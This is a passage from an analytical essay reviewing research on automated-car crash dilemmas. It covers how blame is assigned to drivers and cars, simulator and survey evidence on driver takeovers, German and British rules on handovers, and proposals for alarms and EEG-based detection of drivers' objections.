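| Overrode a correct car and killed a pedestrian | 86.9 | 16.2 |
| Let a mistaken car kill a pedestrian | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Overrode a car heading for one and killed five | 38.0 | 28.1 |
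| Let the car kill five instead of swerving into one | 41.6 | 36.7 |

(The figures in the last row follow from the coefficients of the regression in the preprint, which also reproduce the averages in the row above.)

In the dilemmas, respondents gave slightly more blame for leaving the car alone than for overriding it, though Awad and colleagues don't test that comparison. Respondents gave the human only about half as much blame as in the first study, presumably because someone was going to die either way. So when a car is heading for five people, the prospect of blame seems to give the driver no reason to let it continue.

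But no account described a driver who takes over from a car heading for five people and kills one. Someone afraid of responsibility would dread that act most. The preprint quotes the German ethics commission's rule that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. An observer who agreed with the rule might blame this driver heavily, even though the driver saved four lives on balance. Without a blame rating for this case, we can't say which choice would bring the driver less blame.

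Awad and Levine (2020), the journal version of the same research, adds two further studies and looks at how people divide the blame when the human and the machine have both made a mistake. The human received about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies, but under 4 points more in the dilemmas and under 3 in the last study, which had 2,000 respondents. (The preprint had reported no significant difference in the dilemmas.)

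Much of the original gap arose because respondents judged the machine less harshly when a human was present. A machine that drove with another machine as its backup scored 68 for a fatal mistake, compared with 57 when the backup was human. Respondents judged humans only slightly less harshly when a machine was present. In the preprint's second study, a person who failed to steer away from a pedestrian scored 75.7 in an ordinary car and 70.2 as the backup in an automated one. A passenger in a fully automated car scored 32.6.

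Benvegnù's participants had similar opinions about legal responsibility. On average, they gave the statement that it should rest entirely with the driver 7.2 out of 9 when the driver takes over and hits someone, 5.9 when the driver chooses not to take over, and 2.3 when the driver has no opportunity to. In their view, then, a driver who could take over but leaves the choice to the car avoids much less responsibility than one who cannot take over.

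Observers might blame drivers of Level 3 cars less than these figures imply. The backup driver in the blame experiments had to watch the machine throughout, as at Level 2, whereas a Level 3 driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. The experiments did not test whether observers would forgive such a driver for not intervening before that request.

Blame depends partly on whose job it is to correct a mistake. When a human was driving safely and an emergency system wrongly took control and killed a pedestrian, respondents rated the machine's blame at 83.9 and the human's at 19.3. Awad and colleagues worry that people could learn from such judgements not to correct a machine that overrides them. In that kind of car, doing nothing really would protect the driver from blame.

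### After the car has asked for help

Once a car has requested a takeover, doing nothing does little to protect the driver from blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people a scenario in which a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and told the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

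Fifty people read each of the five versions of the story. The driver had been paying full attention, distracted for a few seconds, or distracted for longer. Some of the distracted drivers had decided to use the car's entertainment system, while others had let their minds wander.

Readers held the driver mainly responsible in every version. On a 100-point scale, the fitted model's estimates were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Readers understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over, but still held them about 10 points more responsible than attentive drivers. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference.

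A driver who freezes after a request to take over can therefore expect blame even from people who accept that the time was too short, which gives the driver a reason to act. But Beckers and colleagues did not include a driver who took over in time and then hit somebody else, so their results don't establish whether acting would bring less blame than freezing.

Drivers are also legally expected to respond to a takeover request. Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has let the driver of a highly automated car turn away from the traffic, but the driver must resume control without delay when the car requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for the way it drives, but only until the time for responding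 to a takeover request runs out.

The two laws could give drivers different incentives in the scene with the failed brakes, where the car announces its path without asking for help. A German driver who realised what had happened might already have a duty to act, so not steering would be legally risky. A British driver would apparently keep the legal protection by doing nothing and could lose it by steering into the second pedestrian. If fear of prosecution affects the choice, drivers who know the law should take over more often in Germany than in Britain.

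### The dislike of letting a machine choose

People who might be glad to escape responsibility also tend to dislike the idea of a machine deciding who dies. The best-known evidence for this aversion is a 2018 paper by Bigman and Gray. Benvegnù's participants showed the same aversion after their session with the simulated car. They gave an average of 3.2 out of 9 to the statement that a car may morally choose whom to save and whom to kill, and 8.1 to the statement that it is right for a self-driving car to let the driver regain control in a critical situation.

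Women objected to the machine's choice more strongly than men (2.2 for women, 3.9 for men) and were less willing to use a fully automated car, but they did not take over significantly more often. Participants overall were less interested in buying an automated car after the experiment than before, probably because they had just spent several minutes hitting pedestrians in one.

Aversion to machine decisions would lead people to take control, even if they then kept the car on the same path, whereas a wish to avoid responsibility would lead them to leave the choice to the car. The same person could have both feelings. Someone might insist on the right to override a car and then be relieved not to use it, much as a patient may demand a say in a treatment and then ask the doctor to decide.

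In Benvegnù's experiment, the button only turned the car off its path, so nobody could take the wheel and stay on the main road. A driver who agreed with the car's choice but wanted to make it personally therefore looked the same in the data as one who left the choice to the car to avoid responsibility. Ju and Kim let people take control and keep the car's course. Students who agreed with the car chose this option far more often when the car was heading for the cliff than when it was heading for the pedestrians. A reluctance to be the one who kills would produce this gap, at least among people with unlimited time to answer a survey. Aversion to machine decisions alone would not, since a machine was deciding who would die in both cases.

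## Whether experiments show what drivers would really do

The evidence for all four explanations comes from surveys and simulators, where nobody is in danger. People may act differently on the road, so their survey answers may not show what they would do there. Two research teams partly tested for such a difference by giving the same people a dilemma at the wheel and then again with time to think. Participants in both studies drove manually, so neither study measured takeovers.

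### A school bus, a truck and sixteen drivers

Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, put 16 drivers aged 30 to 55 in a full-size simulator. After 10 to 12 uneventful minutes, a school bus approached in the opposite lane, and a truck pulled out from behind it, straight at the driver, just as the brakes failed. Drivers could keep going and hit the truck head-on, steer right into barrels or barriers, or steer left into the bus. Every option would probably injure the driver, but only steering left would also endanger the people on the bus.

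Afterwards, the participants watched a video of the scene and named the response they considered most ethical. Eleven of the 16 named one that would spare the bus, but only seven had spared it while driving.

| Response | Named as most ethical | Done at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left, towards the bus | 5 | 9 |
| Steer right, into the barriers | 7 | 3 |
| Don't steer | 4 | 4 |

Eight people did something different from what they later recommended. The published test statistic implies that six of them hit the bus but later recommended against it, and two did the reverse. A split this uneven is common by chance (p = 0.29), and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was probably too small.

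Their explanation is that people can pick an ideal response when they have time to reflect, but may react differently when they have to manoeuvre a car under pressure. They thought it less likely that people simply drive differently in a simulator, because 14 of the 16 found the crash realistic, although most participants complained that the simulator didn't move.

Pradhan and colleagues admit that the drivers may not have noticed the bus, because the truck was coming straight at them. None of the drivers described the event as an ethical choice. If they didn't see the bus, they made no moral choice at the wheel to compare with their later answers.

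Interviewees were also asked which response was most ethical, not what they would do, and someone can believe that hitting the barriers is right but expect to do something else. The four "don't steer" answers were all "brake", which would not have worked. Likewise, the four people at the wheel who didn't steer count as having spared the bus, but some of them may have frozen.

### Hitting a child, before and after a pause

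*Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars* (Lucifora, Grasso and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger gap. Its 84 participants, all students at the University of Messina and mostly women, wore a virtual-reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. When a child suddenly ran into the road, they could hit the child, swerve right into three pedestrians on the pavement, or swerve left into two road workers. At the wheel, 92% hit the child.

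They then drove up to a nearly identical scene, but this time the simulation paused and the experimenter explained the three options. With unlimited time to decide, only 35% chose to hit the child, while 61% chose to hit the workers and 4% the three pedestrians.

Lucifora and colleagues describe the choices at the wheel as mainly utilitarian, since one death is fewer than two or three. But the child was straight ahead, so a driver who froze or braked in a straight line would also have hit the child. The researchers also call the behaviour automatic and point out that trying to stop was less dangerous for the driver than swerving. Quinlan and Cohen criticise research on moral judgement for a similar habit of treating "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as obedience to a moral rule. In the Messina experiment, doing nothing counted as utilitarian, but classifying a choice as utilitarian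 or rule-following doesn't explain why people made it.

The answers given after the pause are also hard to interpret. Three quarters of the people who chose the workers said they had taken the child and the three pedestrians for a family and wanted to protect them. A driver would hardly have had time to work that out, so participants may have been comparing different things in the two scenes. Participants also always drove first. Someone who has just run over a child, and then hears from the experimenter that this was an instinctive reaction, may well want to choose differently the second time.

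The American drivers steered towards the bus more often than in their considered answers, and the Italian drivers stayed in their lane more often. We therefore can't correct survey results by assuming that real drivers always swerve more, or always swerve less, than they say they would.

### When the method matters and when it doesn't

Experiments outside driving have also found gaps between hypothetical and real choices, in both directions. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, offered participants money they could give up to spare someone electric shocks. According to Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, 7% kept any of the money in the hypothetical version, whereas everybody kept some when the money was real.

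Virtual reality seems to make people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which 10% of participants endorsed pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, but 63% pushed him in virtual reality. In an experiment by Patil and colleagues using the runaway trolley dilemma, 76% saved the larger group in the written version and 95% did in virtual reality.

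The best evidence that the experimental method has little effect on people's choices comes from traffic dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* describes two experiments, with 85 and 93 people, in which participants chose which of two obstacles to spare. They saw the dilemma as text or as a realistic street, on a desktop screen or in a headset, and had from 1.2 seconds to unlimited time to choose. Across these conditions, people spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The researchers conclude that the method did not strongly influence decisions.

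One reason may be that the footbridge dilemma makes people weigh the number of lives saved against a rule not to kill someone with their own hands, while in most traffic dilemmas people only compare victims. Another reason may be practice, since these participants faced one pair of obstacles after another and knew what was coming, while the drivers in the bus and child scenarios were meant to be surprised. Perhaps people value the same victims whatever the method, but often fail to act on those values when an emergency surprises them.

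### Time pressure, practice and self-sacrifice

Walker's (2020) University of Lincoln master's thesis, *Evaluating Human Decisions During Time and Actor Independent Variables*, illustrates both problems. Walker first surveyed 202 people online, using pictures of a car that had to hit one thing or another. In some pictures the car could spare the people on the road by hitting a bollard and killing its occupants. Respondents with a three-second limit chose the bollard more often than those with unlimited time (p = 0.012).

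Walker says this made self-sacrifice twice as likely, which is an exaggeration. The coefficient of 0.512 means the odds rose by about 67%, so someone who would otherwise have chosen the bollard half the time would choose it about 63% of the time. Walker also asked some respondents to answer as bystanders, who were not sacrificing themselves.

The survey's effect of time pressure did not reappear in virtual reality. Forty people sat in a simulated automated car and pressed a button to choose between a lane with a man in it and a lane with a barrier. Walker told them that hitting the barrier would kill them. They hit the man in 34% of the trials with a time limit and 29% of those without one, so self-sacrifice was slightly less common under time pressure, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a rise of about 30% in the odds of self-sacrifice,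 well below the 67% rise in the survey.

Walker concludes that the survey result was a false positive, which is plausible because the thesis tested many effects. But the two experiments differed in the number of people on the road as well as in realism, since the survey could include up to five. Pucci and Gagliardi list a driving experiment with 60 people in which time pressure did increase self-sacrifice, so the question is still open.

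Walker's most useful result for judging other experiments is that people's choices changed after the first trial. Half of the participants hit the man on the first of their four trials, compared with 26% on the later ones. On the first trial, about 70% moved from the left lane into the right one, whether it contained the man or the barrier, though this preference was not statistically significant. Some participants had pressed the wrong button, while others had dodged the barrier before they noticed the man.

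After that, most participants chose to spare him. Many driving experiments give each person a series of dilemmas and combine the results, so they mainly measure practised choices, whereas a real driver would be facing the dilemma for the first time.

The interviews also raise doubts about what "self-sacrifice" meant to the participants. Twelve of the 40 said they had relied on airbags and other safety features to protect them. If they expected to survive hitting the barrier, they weren't choosing between their own death and someone else's.

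### A third answer

Surveys can also create preferences by forcing people to choose. In November 2021, 406 people took an online survey that let them answer "no preference" instead of telling an automated car to swerve or continue. Swerving would spare the pedestrians and endanger the passengers. Respondents wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of cases and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. Without the "no preference" option, the share for swerving could have been anywhere between 62.5% and 81.4%.

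People had no preference most often when there were equal numbers in the car and on the road, although a statistical analysis found no feature of the scenes that reliably predicted this answer. Drivers with no preference would have little reason to take over. An experiment that makes everyone pick a lane can't distinguish them from people who feel strongly about the outcome.

Half the respondents had a 15-second limit, which made them more likely to choose to swerve. The limit was close to the average time people had needed in a trial run, so the pressure was mild. The result is weak evidence of what someone would do with two or three seconds to act.

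### What working brakes would change

In the scene with the failed brakes, a driver with the average takeover time would cover about 38 of the 55 metres before doing anything. If the brakes worked and the road were dry, the car could then stop in about 12 metres, just short of the pedestrian, so the scene is a dilemma only because the brakes have failed.

Experimenters who want to force a choice therefore have to disable the brakes, weaken them as Moran did, or leave too little room to stop. People still try to brake. Fourteen of Pradhan's 16 drivers pressed the disabled brake pedal, and because almost everyone did, the researchers ignored braking when they classified the responses. Several of Walker's participants, who had no brake pedal, said they would have braked in real life. In a survey by Meder and colleagues, people also preferred that an automated car stay in its lane and make an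 emergency stop.

Braking can reduce harm even when the car can't stop in time. One second of hard braking slows a car from 50 km/h to about 21 km/h, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 21 km/h than at 50. Taking over and braking hard while staying on the same path may therefore do far less harm than leaving the car alone, and may also do less harm than swerving into someone else.

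In an experiment without brakes, that driver has to steer at somebody or appear to accept the car's choice. Such experiments probably overestimate how often drivers would steer into one person to save another. They also leave out what may be the most common takeover in a real emergency. (A working automated car would normally be braking already, but a driver might still press the pedal.)

### Too rare and too artificial

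Some critics think these dilemmas are too unusual to teach us anything about designing cars. Lucifora and colleagues cite the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that the dilemmas rarely occur on real roads and that, when they do, the car is moving too fast for anyone to choose in time.

Robinson and colleagues object more to how artificial the experimental scenarios are than to how rare they are. Many surveys tell respondents exactly who will die, whereas a real driver can only guess. Knowing the outcome can change people's answers. In one survey that Robinson and colleagues review, by Pickering and colleagues, 92.4% of respondents wanted the car to swerve into a barrier to save one pedestrian when they did not know how badly anyone would be hurt. Respondents who knew the consequences chose whichever option would cause the least severe injuries.

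Robinson and colleagues still recommend studying dilemmas, which they call "rare but not impossible", in driving simulators or virtual reality. They also point out that programming a car simply to brake is itself a moral policy. That policy would need some justification if the car braked but still hit a child when it could have swerved into a wall.

Defenders of the experiments reply that controlled cases isolate causes. Lucifora and colleagues regard the trolley dilemma as a simplified version of less extreme choices that drivers face, and Walker notes that narrowing the options makes them easier to compare. If two groups of drivers see the same street and pedestrians, but the car announces a different path to each group, a clear difference in takeovers must come from the announced path. Real crashes differ in so many ways that they could hardly show the effect of the path alone.

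The reply is convincing about causes but not about rates. An experiment can show that a worse outcome on the car's announced path makes people more likely to take over, without showing that 60% of real drivers would do so. Even a cause may have a different effect in another setting. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved a trolley problem to a more familiar context, and the effect of the decision-maker's role on people's judgements reversed.

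People are less willing to break moral rules when a dilemma seems implausible, according to *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*. If this applies to driving, an implausible experimental scenario could make people seem more reluctant to steer into someone than they really are.

When FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people more information about the context of a hypothetical choice, their answers moved closer to real behaviour, so better descriptions may help surveys predict what drivers would do. *Goodness behind a wheel* also argues for virtual reality, because written dilemmas leave out cues from the situation and readers interpret them in different ways. This is a reason to prefer Ju and Kim's video survey to their text survey.

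### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would have to surprise each participant with a single emergency. Participants would first ride in a simulated Level 3 car for a long time, busy with a phone or a film, without knowing that the study was about moral choices. Pradhan's design had an uneventful drive, a hidden purpose and a single crash, but it had no automation or working brakes.

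The hazard would appear too close for the car to stop. The car would brake by itself and announce which lane it would stay in, and the driver could brake harder, steer, do both or do nothing. The researchers would record whether the driver took over, when each pedal and steering input began, which way the car finally went, and how fast it was moving when it hit someone. They could then distinguish a driver who braked at once and chose a lane later from one who never touched the controls.

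Leaving the other lane empty for some participants, as in the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, would show how many people were too slow to steer away. An eye tracker and a short interview would help establish whether drivers had noticed both pedestrians. A separate group would watch the scene on video and say what they would do, rather than what would be most ethical. Using different people would keep the experience of driving from influencing the answers.

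The sample would have to be large because each person could provide only one result. Researchers would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between takeover rates of 40% and 60% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing three levels of harm on the announced path (worse, equal and lesser), each with two time budgets, would require six groups, or about 600 drivers, plus any in the control groups.

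## Whether the car should hand the driver the choice

Nobody has yet run an experiment like that, but designers of Level 3 cars must already decide what happens when a crash is unavoidable and someone is at the wheel. They can let the driver make the final decision, keep the car in control, or have someone choose before the journey. "Handing the driver the choice" can mean asking the driver to take over or only allowing the driver to override the car.

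### The driver, the car or a decision in advance

The best argument for letting the driver make the final decision is that nobody else is entitled to decide whether the driver dies. The German report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) makes this argument with an example much like Ju and Kim's. A car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead, and a human driver could either go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer has already chosen the cliff, someone else has decided that the driver will die, even if that decision is ethically correct.

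The commission also pointed out that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can take the circumstances of the emergency into account afterwards. It did not think that programmers could turn such judgements into general rules beforehand.

This argument holds only if the driver actually makes a decision. With one or two seconds to act, many participants in the experiments dodged, pressed blindly or ran out of time. Not every driver wants the choice either. Ju and Kim cite a study in which 94% of drivers wanted to be alerted to an emergency, but only 64% wanted the car to ask them to approve its decision or take over. So at least 30% wanted to be alerted without being asked to decide.

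The main argument for keeping the car in control is that the driver may not be paying attention or have time to take over. Waymo, which builds driverless cars, found in internal tests that people trusted its Level 3 technology too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take over safely. In a safety report quoted in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, Waymo calls this the "handoff problem" and gives it as one reason for building cars that never need a human driver.

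The public might accept a car that made the choice itself. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, people judged human drivers and automated cars in much the same way, but had a stronger preference for the cars to minimise harm. They were judging other motorists, so the results don't show whether they would leave the car in control if they were in the driver's seat.

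A car that keeps control still needs instructions. Germany's patent office, the DPMA, points out that developers have to define how the car would "decide" between two unavoidable accidents while they are designing it. So in practice someone always chooses the car's default before the journey, and the dispute is over whether that should be the owner, the manufacturer or the legislature.

The best argument for deciding in advance is that nobody yet knows who the victims will be. The Ethics Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. Programming cars to reduce the number of casualties could be justified in the same way, provided it lowers the risk equally for every road user. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. Its members could not agree on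 what should happen when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved.

Letting each owner choose a setting makes it harder to keep the risk equal, because an owner could protect the occupants at the expense of pedestrians. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, a choice experiment by Kim, Cho and colleagues, male, urban and lower-income respondents were more likely to prefer cars that protect drivers. With individual settings, a pedestrian's safety might therefore depend on who owns the approaching car.

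People may also choose differently when they decide in advance. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a study by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which people programming a car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator. An advance setting could therefore save pedestrians whom the same owner would have hit while driving. It could also commit owners to a sacrifice they would refuse in the moment, so it would matter a great deal whether they could still override the setting.

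### The German rules on sudden handovers

The Ethics Commission sided only partly with the driver. Its rules say that manufacturers must design highly automated cars so that they hardly ever need to hand over abruptly to the driver, and that in an emergency the car must reach a "safe condition" without human help. When the car does hand over, the driver needs enough time to take over. If there isn't enough time, the car should keep the control it needs to bring itself to a condition of minimal risk.

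These rules limit what the car may require of the driver, but they do not stop the driver from overriding it. The commission asked whether drivers might have a duty not to take over if the car is safer. It left that question to democratic decision, adding that no ethical rule always places safety before freedom. It insisted that the driver must be able to tell at any time who is responsible for control.

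In the failed-brakes scene, the commission's approach would count against a sudden takeover request but would not necessarily prevent the driver from grabbing the wheel. It is less helpful on what the car should do, because a car without brakes may be unable to reach a safe condition. The commission also prohibits any distinction based on personal features, so the car cannot choose a victim by age or sex.

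On 23 August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. UN Regulation 157 later took a similar approach to handovers, but its exception for severe failures leaves out the emergency in our scene.

In 2021, Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. This settles part of the choice in advance, but only for vehicles that need no driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the driver's legal position during a handover. None of these rules appears to cover whether a Level 3 car should tell its driver whom it is about to hit.

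### Announcing danger and concealing safety

Ju and Kim propose that the car should tell drivers its path only when that path endangers them. They worry that drivers will deliberately wait out the takeover period, because the manufacturer may be liable until it ends, and that the delay will make accidents worse. Far more of the students in their study said they would take over when their own lives were at stake. Ju and Kim infer that drivers will act if warned of danger, but will be more inclined to leave the decision to the car if told they are safe.

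The first half of the proposal is easy to defend, because a driver whose car is heading for a cliff would want to know and might be able to do something about it. Ju and Kim also suggest a warning that grows louder, like the sound of an approaching object, which earlier research had found effective for emergency braking.

Withholding the path from drivers who are safe is more troubling, because it would work by leaving them afraid for their own lives when they had no reason to be. Drivers who wanted to save the pedestrians would also lose their clearest reason to take over, and 38% of the students wanted to save them even if it meant dying themselves. A defender could say that the car isn't lying. It would be harder to argue that a driver with a few seconds to act needs as few messages as possible, because Ju and Kim's purpose is to influence the driver's decision.

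The concealment also could not last. If the car announced its path only when the driver was in danger, a driver who knew the policy would take silence to mean that they were safe. The manufacturer would therefore have to keep the policy secret too, which would be difficult once owners compared experiences or a court examined a crash.

The survey does not test the proposal, because Ju and Kim told every participant which path the car would take. We can only guess what people would do if they weren't told. If they thought either path equally likely, and their takeover rate fell halfway between the two rates in the survey, about 74% would take over, compared with 59% of those who knew the car would hit the pedestrians.

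Even those extra takeovers might not save anyone. Ju and Kim think the students who relied on the car when it was heading for the pedestrians were content with its path. If silence led these students to take the wheel, many would presumably hit the pedestrians anyway. In a real emergency, a driver who took over could help by braking harder or finding a gap, but the survey offered neither option.

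To test the proposal, researchers would need two groups that heard no announcement, only one of which knew what silence meant. They would also have to measure how much harm each group caused, since a higher takeover rate is not a benefit in itself.

Ju and Kim would extend handovers to Level 4 cars when a decision directly affects the driver's safety. Drivers who preferred to leave such decisions to the car would have to give it permission to make them, even in life-threatening situations. Asking for that permission before the journey would respect the driver's choice without using any of the few seconds available in an emergency. Asking during the emergency would bring back the sudden handover the German commission wanted to avoid, possibly to a driver who had been asleep.

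### When asking the driver improves the decision

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) offers a way to measure how good the driver's decision is if the car does ask for one. Its tasks were ordinary driving decisions, not moral dilemmas: whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction, whether to overtake a slow vehicle, and whether to take a longer or shorter route. The car suggested a decision, and the driver could accept or reject it.

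The researchers first asked 315 people in China to rate each combination of suggestion and decision from −10 to 10, assuming that the system was always right. These ratings, called "perceived gains and losses", cover both safety and time saved. To account for the system's mistakes, the researchers then calculated the expected gain as *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *G*′, where *p* is the system's accuracy, *G* is the rating of the driver's decision when the suggestion is right, and *G*′ is its rating when the suggestion is wrong. The optimal perceived gain is the highest total a driver could expect, and the actual achieved gain is the total for the decisions the driver made.

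The published average ratings for the collision task give these results:

| Car's suggestion | Driver's decision | Gain if the car is right | Gain if the car is wrong | Expected gain at 90% accuracy | Expected gain at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 | 5.04 | 3.44 |
| Avoid | Don't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 | −3.29 | −1.27 |
| Don't avoid | Avoid | 0.25 | 5.57 | 0.78 | 2.38 |
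| Don't avoid | Don't avoid | 2.77 | −3.96 | 2.10 | 0.08 |

At 90% accuracy, the driver does best to follow whichever suggestion the car makes. At 60%, it is better to avoid the other vehicle regardless of the suggestion, because an unnecessary manoeuvre is much less bad than a crash. After a "don't avoid" suggestion, the two choices are equally good at about 79% accuracy, so a driver with these values should follow that suggestion only if the system is more accurate than that.

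With unlimited time, 54 people fell short of the optimum by 15.4% on average. Another 54 people used a system described as 90% accurate and had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to press a key after hearing its suggestion. They fell short by 48.8%, 38.4% and 24.4% respectively. These times cover only the decision, because the participants were already watching the screen and did not have to steer or brake.

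Under time pressure, people followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two. One participant reported having "no time to think but to press what I hear". This counts against asking drivers at very short notice. If drivers just repeat the car's suggestion, they add no judgement of their own, but they may become responsible for the result. The researchers suggest that a car could decide alone when it expects the driver to agree.

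But the reported results are not fully consistent. By the average ratings, following the car is the best policy in all three tasks at 90% accuracy. Someone who always followed the car should therefore have reached the optimum, yet in the collision task the reported gap from the optimum widened as people followed the car more. This measure needs a clearer explanation before an engineer could use it to judge drivers.

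The researchers then tried to improve decisions with an alarm. Eight students each completed 12 trials with no alarm, 12 with an alarm every time, and 12 with an alarm only when earlier results suggested people would choose badly. This selective alarm sounded before overtaking and route decisions with a time limit of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds.

Participants achieved 79.0% of the optimal gain with the selective alarm, 40.5% with an alarm that always sounded, and 29.0% with no alarm. With the selective alarm, they made 38.4% more correct decisions than with no alarm, but only 4.3% more than with the alarm that always sounded. Some participants said they would become indifferent to constant beeping.

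Eight people are too few to settle how well the alarm works. The result without an alarm was also unusually poor compared with the previous experiment, where the gaps imply that people achieved between 51% and 76% of the optimum. The new trials varied the system's accuracy as well as the time, which may explain part of the difference. The students with the selective alarm did only slightly better than the earlier participants who had 2.5 seconds and no alarm.

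The alarm would also use up time in a real emergency. In the study, its three beeps lasted one second but sounded before the suggestion, so they did not shorten the time for deciding. A driver four seconds from two pedestrians would lose a quarter of that time to the alarm.

Applying the model to a moral dilemma would mean replacing safety and time with the value of the people at risk. In a symmetric dilemma, both choices might then have the same expected gain, in which case no alarm could direct the driver to a better one. In an asymmetric dilemma, an alarm might help, but only if the car's system weighted each outcome as the driver did.

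### Reading an objection from the brain

A car might detect its driver's objection without waiting for the driver to move the wheel. Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann looked for such an objection in brain activity in an experiment at the University of Oldenburg, reported in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025).

The 34 participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They looked at still pictures from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom automated cars should spare, and chose an outcome at their own pace. They then saw a decision they believed came from an artificial intelligence, but it came from a fixed program. Each participant saw 100 dilemmas twice, once with a decision that matched their own and once with one that did not.

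Participants' brain responses were larger when the decision differed from their own, first about 322 to 422 milliseconds after the decision appeared and again between 500 and 900 milliseconds. Researchers associate both responses with how significant something is to the viewer. The later difference was clearer (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.004) and spread over more of the scalp. Participants also rated decisions they disagreed with as less acceptable.

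Bertheau and colleagues suggest that such responses could eventually help cars recognise unacceptable situations and adapt. This might be especially useful for people who cannot easily press a button or turn a wheel. But the differences are averages over many decisions, and a car would have to interpret a single response. Averaging 100 responses reduces random noise about tenfold, so the signal would be much harder to detect in one emergency. The researchers say that cars would need programs trained to classify individual responses, and better recordings from people on the move.

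Even a clear signal might not mean that the driver objects to the car's choice. The earlier response may partly reflect surprise, and a brake failure would itself surprise the driver. Participants had also chosen before they saw the machine's decision, whereas a driver who has just looked up from a phone may not have a preference for the car to contradict.

Time would also be short. Suppose the driver in the scene with the failed brakes understands the announced path two seconds after the alarm. The later brain response would end 0.9 seconds after that, leaving 1.1 seconds before impact. A hard swerve takes about one second to move the car 2.5 metres sideways, so a computer would have roughly a tenth of a second to interpret the signal and start the swerve. Using only the earlier response would leave about half a second, but that response showed a weaker difference. If the driver took three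 seconds to understand the scene, there would be no time to use either response.

Acting on the signal also raises a moral objection, because the car would steer into the second pedestrian in response to an involuntary reaction that the driver might have overruled a moment later. People who are reluctant to cause harm by acting could find that the car had caused it in response to their brain activity.

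More realistically, the car could collect such responses over many ordinary journeys and use them to adjust how it drives, with the driver's consent. It could then average repeated reactions and ask the driver afterwards what they meant. Bertheau and colleagues did not test whether reactions to a late lane change or a short following distance would predict anyone's choice between two pedestrians.
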